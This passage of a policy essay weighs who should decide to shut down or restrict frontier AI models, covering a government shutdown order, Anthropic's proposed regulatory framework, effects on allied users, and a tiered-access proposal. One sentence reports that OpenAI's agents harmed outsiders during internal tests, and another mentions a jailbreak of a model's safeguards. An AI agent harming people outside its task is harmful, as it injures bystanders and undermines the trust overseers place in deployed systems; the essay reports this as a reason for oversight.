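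Developers also decide who keeps access, and may favour important customers or partners. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, raises the questions of who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone who is refused can do about it. It acknowledges that there are good reasons for tiers, but calls for developers and governments to use shared standards.

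OpenAI has proposed outside evaluation of frontier models, but the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The institute adds that most of what the scheme needs to work has not been built. In a November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on AI capability that would rise only as safeguards were proven. Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement. The developer would therefore still make the final decision, but under more scrutiny.

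### Developers also profit from delay

A government could be right to overrule a developer on whether to switch off a model, even if the government knows less about the model. It doesn't lose subscription revenue when the model goes offline. It can bind every company at once, so a cautious developer doesn't have to lose customers to a reckless one. It may also have intelligence about attackers that it can't share with a company, and voters can remove it.

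According to Willing, David Sacks said Anthropic was responsible for patching any hole in Fable's safeguards, "big or small", because it had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and asked the government to regulate it. Mishcon de Reya argues that if other public models could do the same things, the claim that Mythos was too powerful to release looks exaggerated. If they couldn't, Anthropic had not satisfactorily explained why it released Fable. Both of Anthropic's claims can be true if this particular jailbreak exposed only ordinary abilities, but outsiders need test results to check that.

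Officials may order too many shutdowns, whereas a developer would order too few. The public may blame officials for an attack they failed to stop, but hardly anyone will blame them for the software repairs that defenders could not make during a shutdown. Officials' budgets also don't cover customers' losses.

The government may also have other quarrels with the company. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow Claude's use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A federal judge found that the government's measures appeared designed to punish the company, according to Mishcon de Reya. Two days after Fable went offline, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated kicking Anthropic out of the department, Fortune (2026) reported. This doesn't show that the June order was retaliation, but an agency can't easily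 rule that out when its power is open-ended and its reasons are unpublished.

Government control can favour chosen customers too. When officials approved GPT-5.6 Sol's users one by one, each rejected company had reason to wonder whether it was turned down for security or political reasons. The RUSI commentary warns that each developer may have to negotiate its terms with the government alone, and that a company already designated a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse. The government could then shape what the company sells without passing a law. A developer might also welcome the arrangement, since close ties to the national security agencies can bring contracts and keep competitors out.

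### A process set out in law

Before it received the June order, Anthropic was asking for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Amodei wanted Trump's voluntary tests made mandatory. Anthropic's detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

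Anthropic (2026) lists four violations that could lead a government agency to act:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

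The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests several checks on this power that lawmakers could combine. The agency might have to go to court, act only on the four listed violations, and treat equally capable models alike. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could get a temporary remedy that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

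The temporary remedy is a good way to combine speed with accountability, because the government's shutdown order expires unless officials justify continuing it. The June directive had no such deadline and lasted 18 days. A court would still need judges and technical advisers who could assess the evidence within days.

The other checks could be too strict. Suppose the agency could act only on the four violations, and someone found a dangerous jailbreak within days of a model's release. The developer would have filed its reports, and the evaluator would have tested the model before anyone knew of the jailbreak, so the agency would have to wait for a new assessment even if the danger was obvious. A fifth ground, new evidence that an approved tester had reproduced, would let the agency act sooner, but not on a rumour.

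In November Amodei extended the idea to models that a company uses only internally. Stanton reports that he wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to run mandatory tests. He also wants the government to be able to block releases, internal use and even training if the risk to the public is unacceptable. A "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary and secret decisions. Including internal use makes sense after OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders during internal tests. Parekh calls the combined plan "something close to a license to train" and notes that the government could stop a training run even without an imminent danger.

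Publishing the tests would let developers know in advance what would lead to a shutdown and what would end it. But developers can train their models to pass a public test, and detailed biological or hacking tests could help attackers. An agency could publish the abilities it measures, the passing standard and the appeals process while keeping the questions secret, as schools do with exams. Trump's order keeps the threshold itself classified, which makes decisions much harder for developers and customers to predict.

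Large developers could still capture such a system by helping to write its tests and supplying its experts. The revenue and spending thresholds would spare small companies the paperwork, which partly answers the accusation that Anthropic wants to burden newcomers. In its framework, Anthropic also suggests pooling the funding for evaluators and randomly assigning evaluators to developers so that companies can't choose a lenient one. These measures would help, but qualified evaluators are few, and Anthropic admits that a mature pool of them doesn't yet exist.

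The law is also unlikely to take effect soon. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed. According to Parekh, Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that most state laws could exceed, and says that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. As in the earlier example, a developer that expects to pay for more of the harm has a stronger reason to withdraw a model early, so keeping that liability matters.

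### Users in allied countries

Even a fair American process might give little protection to people who live elsewhere. Nadia Kadhim, who runs the European research organisation Aithos, told Willing that necessary services could stop without proper notice or a right to appeal. The EU's powers don't solve this, because Article 93 lets the Commission cut off Europeans' access to a model but doesn't let it keep a model available to them. When Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June, US companies and agencies regained access first.

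Allied governments have responded by trying to reduce their dependence. Britain has announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, although Mishcon de Reya says that no British model competes with Fable or Mythos and that the gap won't close quickly. The RUSI commentary predicts that countries that can't build their own frontier models will rely more on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

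This affects safety as well as trade. A hospital that moves from Claude to an open-weight model protects itself against an American shutdown, but nobody can then withdraw the new model if it proves dangerous. Each shutdown that looks arbitrary may therefore push more users to models that later shutdowns cannot reach. The United States could reduce this effect by showing its evidence to allied governments and letting them vouch for essential users, who would be exempt as named American organisations were under the June licence. It would have to trust those governments' checks, and shutdowns would be somewhat slower.

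### Could an independent body run the tiers?

Some researchers think developers should not make the decisions about access. Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of AI system in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Anyone could use the first tier, which is for learning, even anonymously. The second tier is for research and business, and its users would face more checks as the systems became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the third tier, which is for frontier systems. Their use would be logged, and their access could be revoked.

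Four things determine a system's tier: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use it (D), and its purpose and safety record (S). Each points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one wins:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes to assign the tiers and an international standards body to publish the criteria. They compare that body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the technical rules that let computers communicate. Such a body would have no subscription revenue to lose and could apply the same criteria to every developer.

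The highest-tier rule is cautious, but it would put a simple model sold for a narrow task in aviation or finance in the third tier because of its field, even if the model could do little harm. The proposal also doesn't specify how much access should narrow as danger rises. The comparison with internet standards is weaker than it looks, because companies follow those standards voluntarily so that their products work together, whereas a developer gains nothing commercially by turning customers away.

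Toh and Jain acknowledge that their plan depends on institutions and tests that are still young, that it concentrates powerful AI in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish weights anyway. The plan also leaves open who would compensate customers when the body moved a popular model into a stricter tier. The body would not run the servers, so in an emergency it would have to ask the developer to cut off access, and someone would still need the legal power to make the developer comply.
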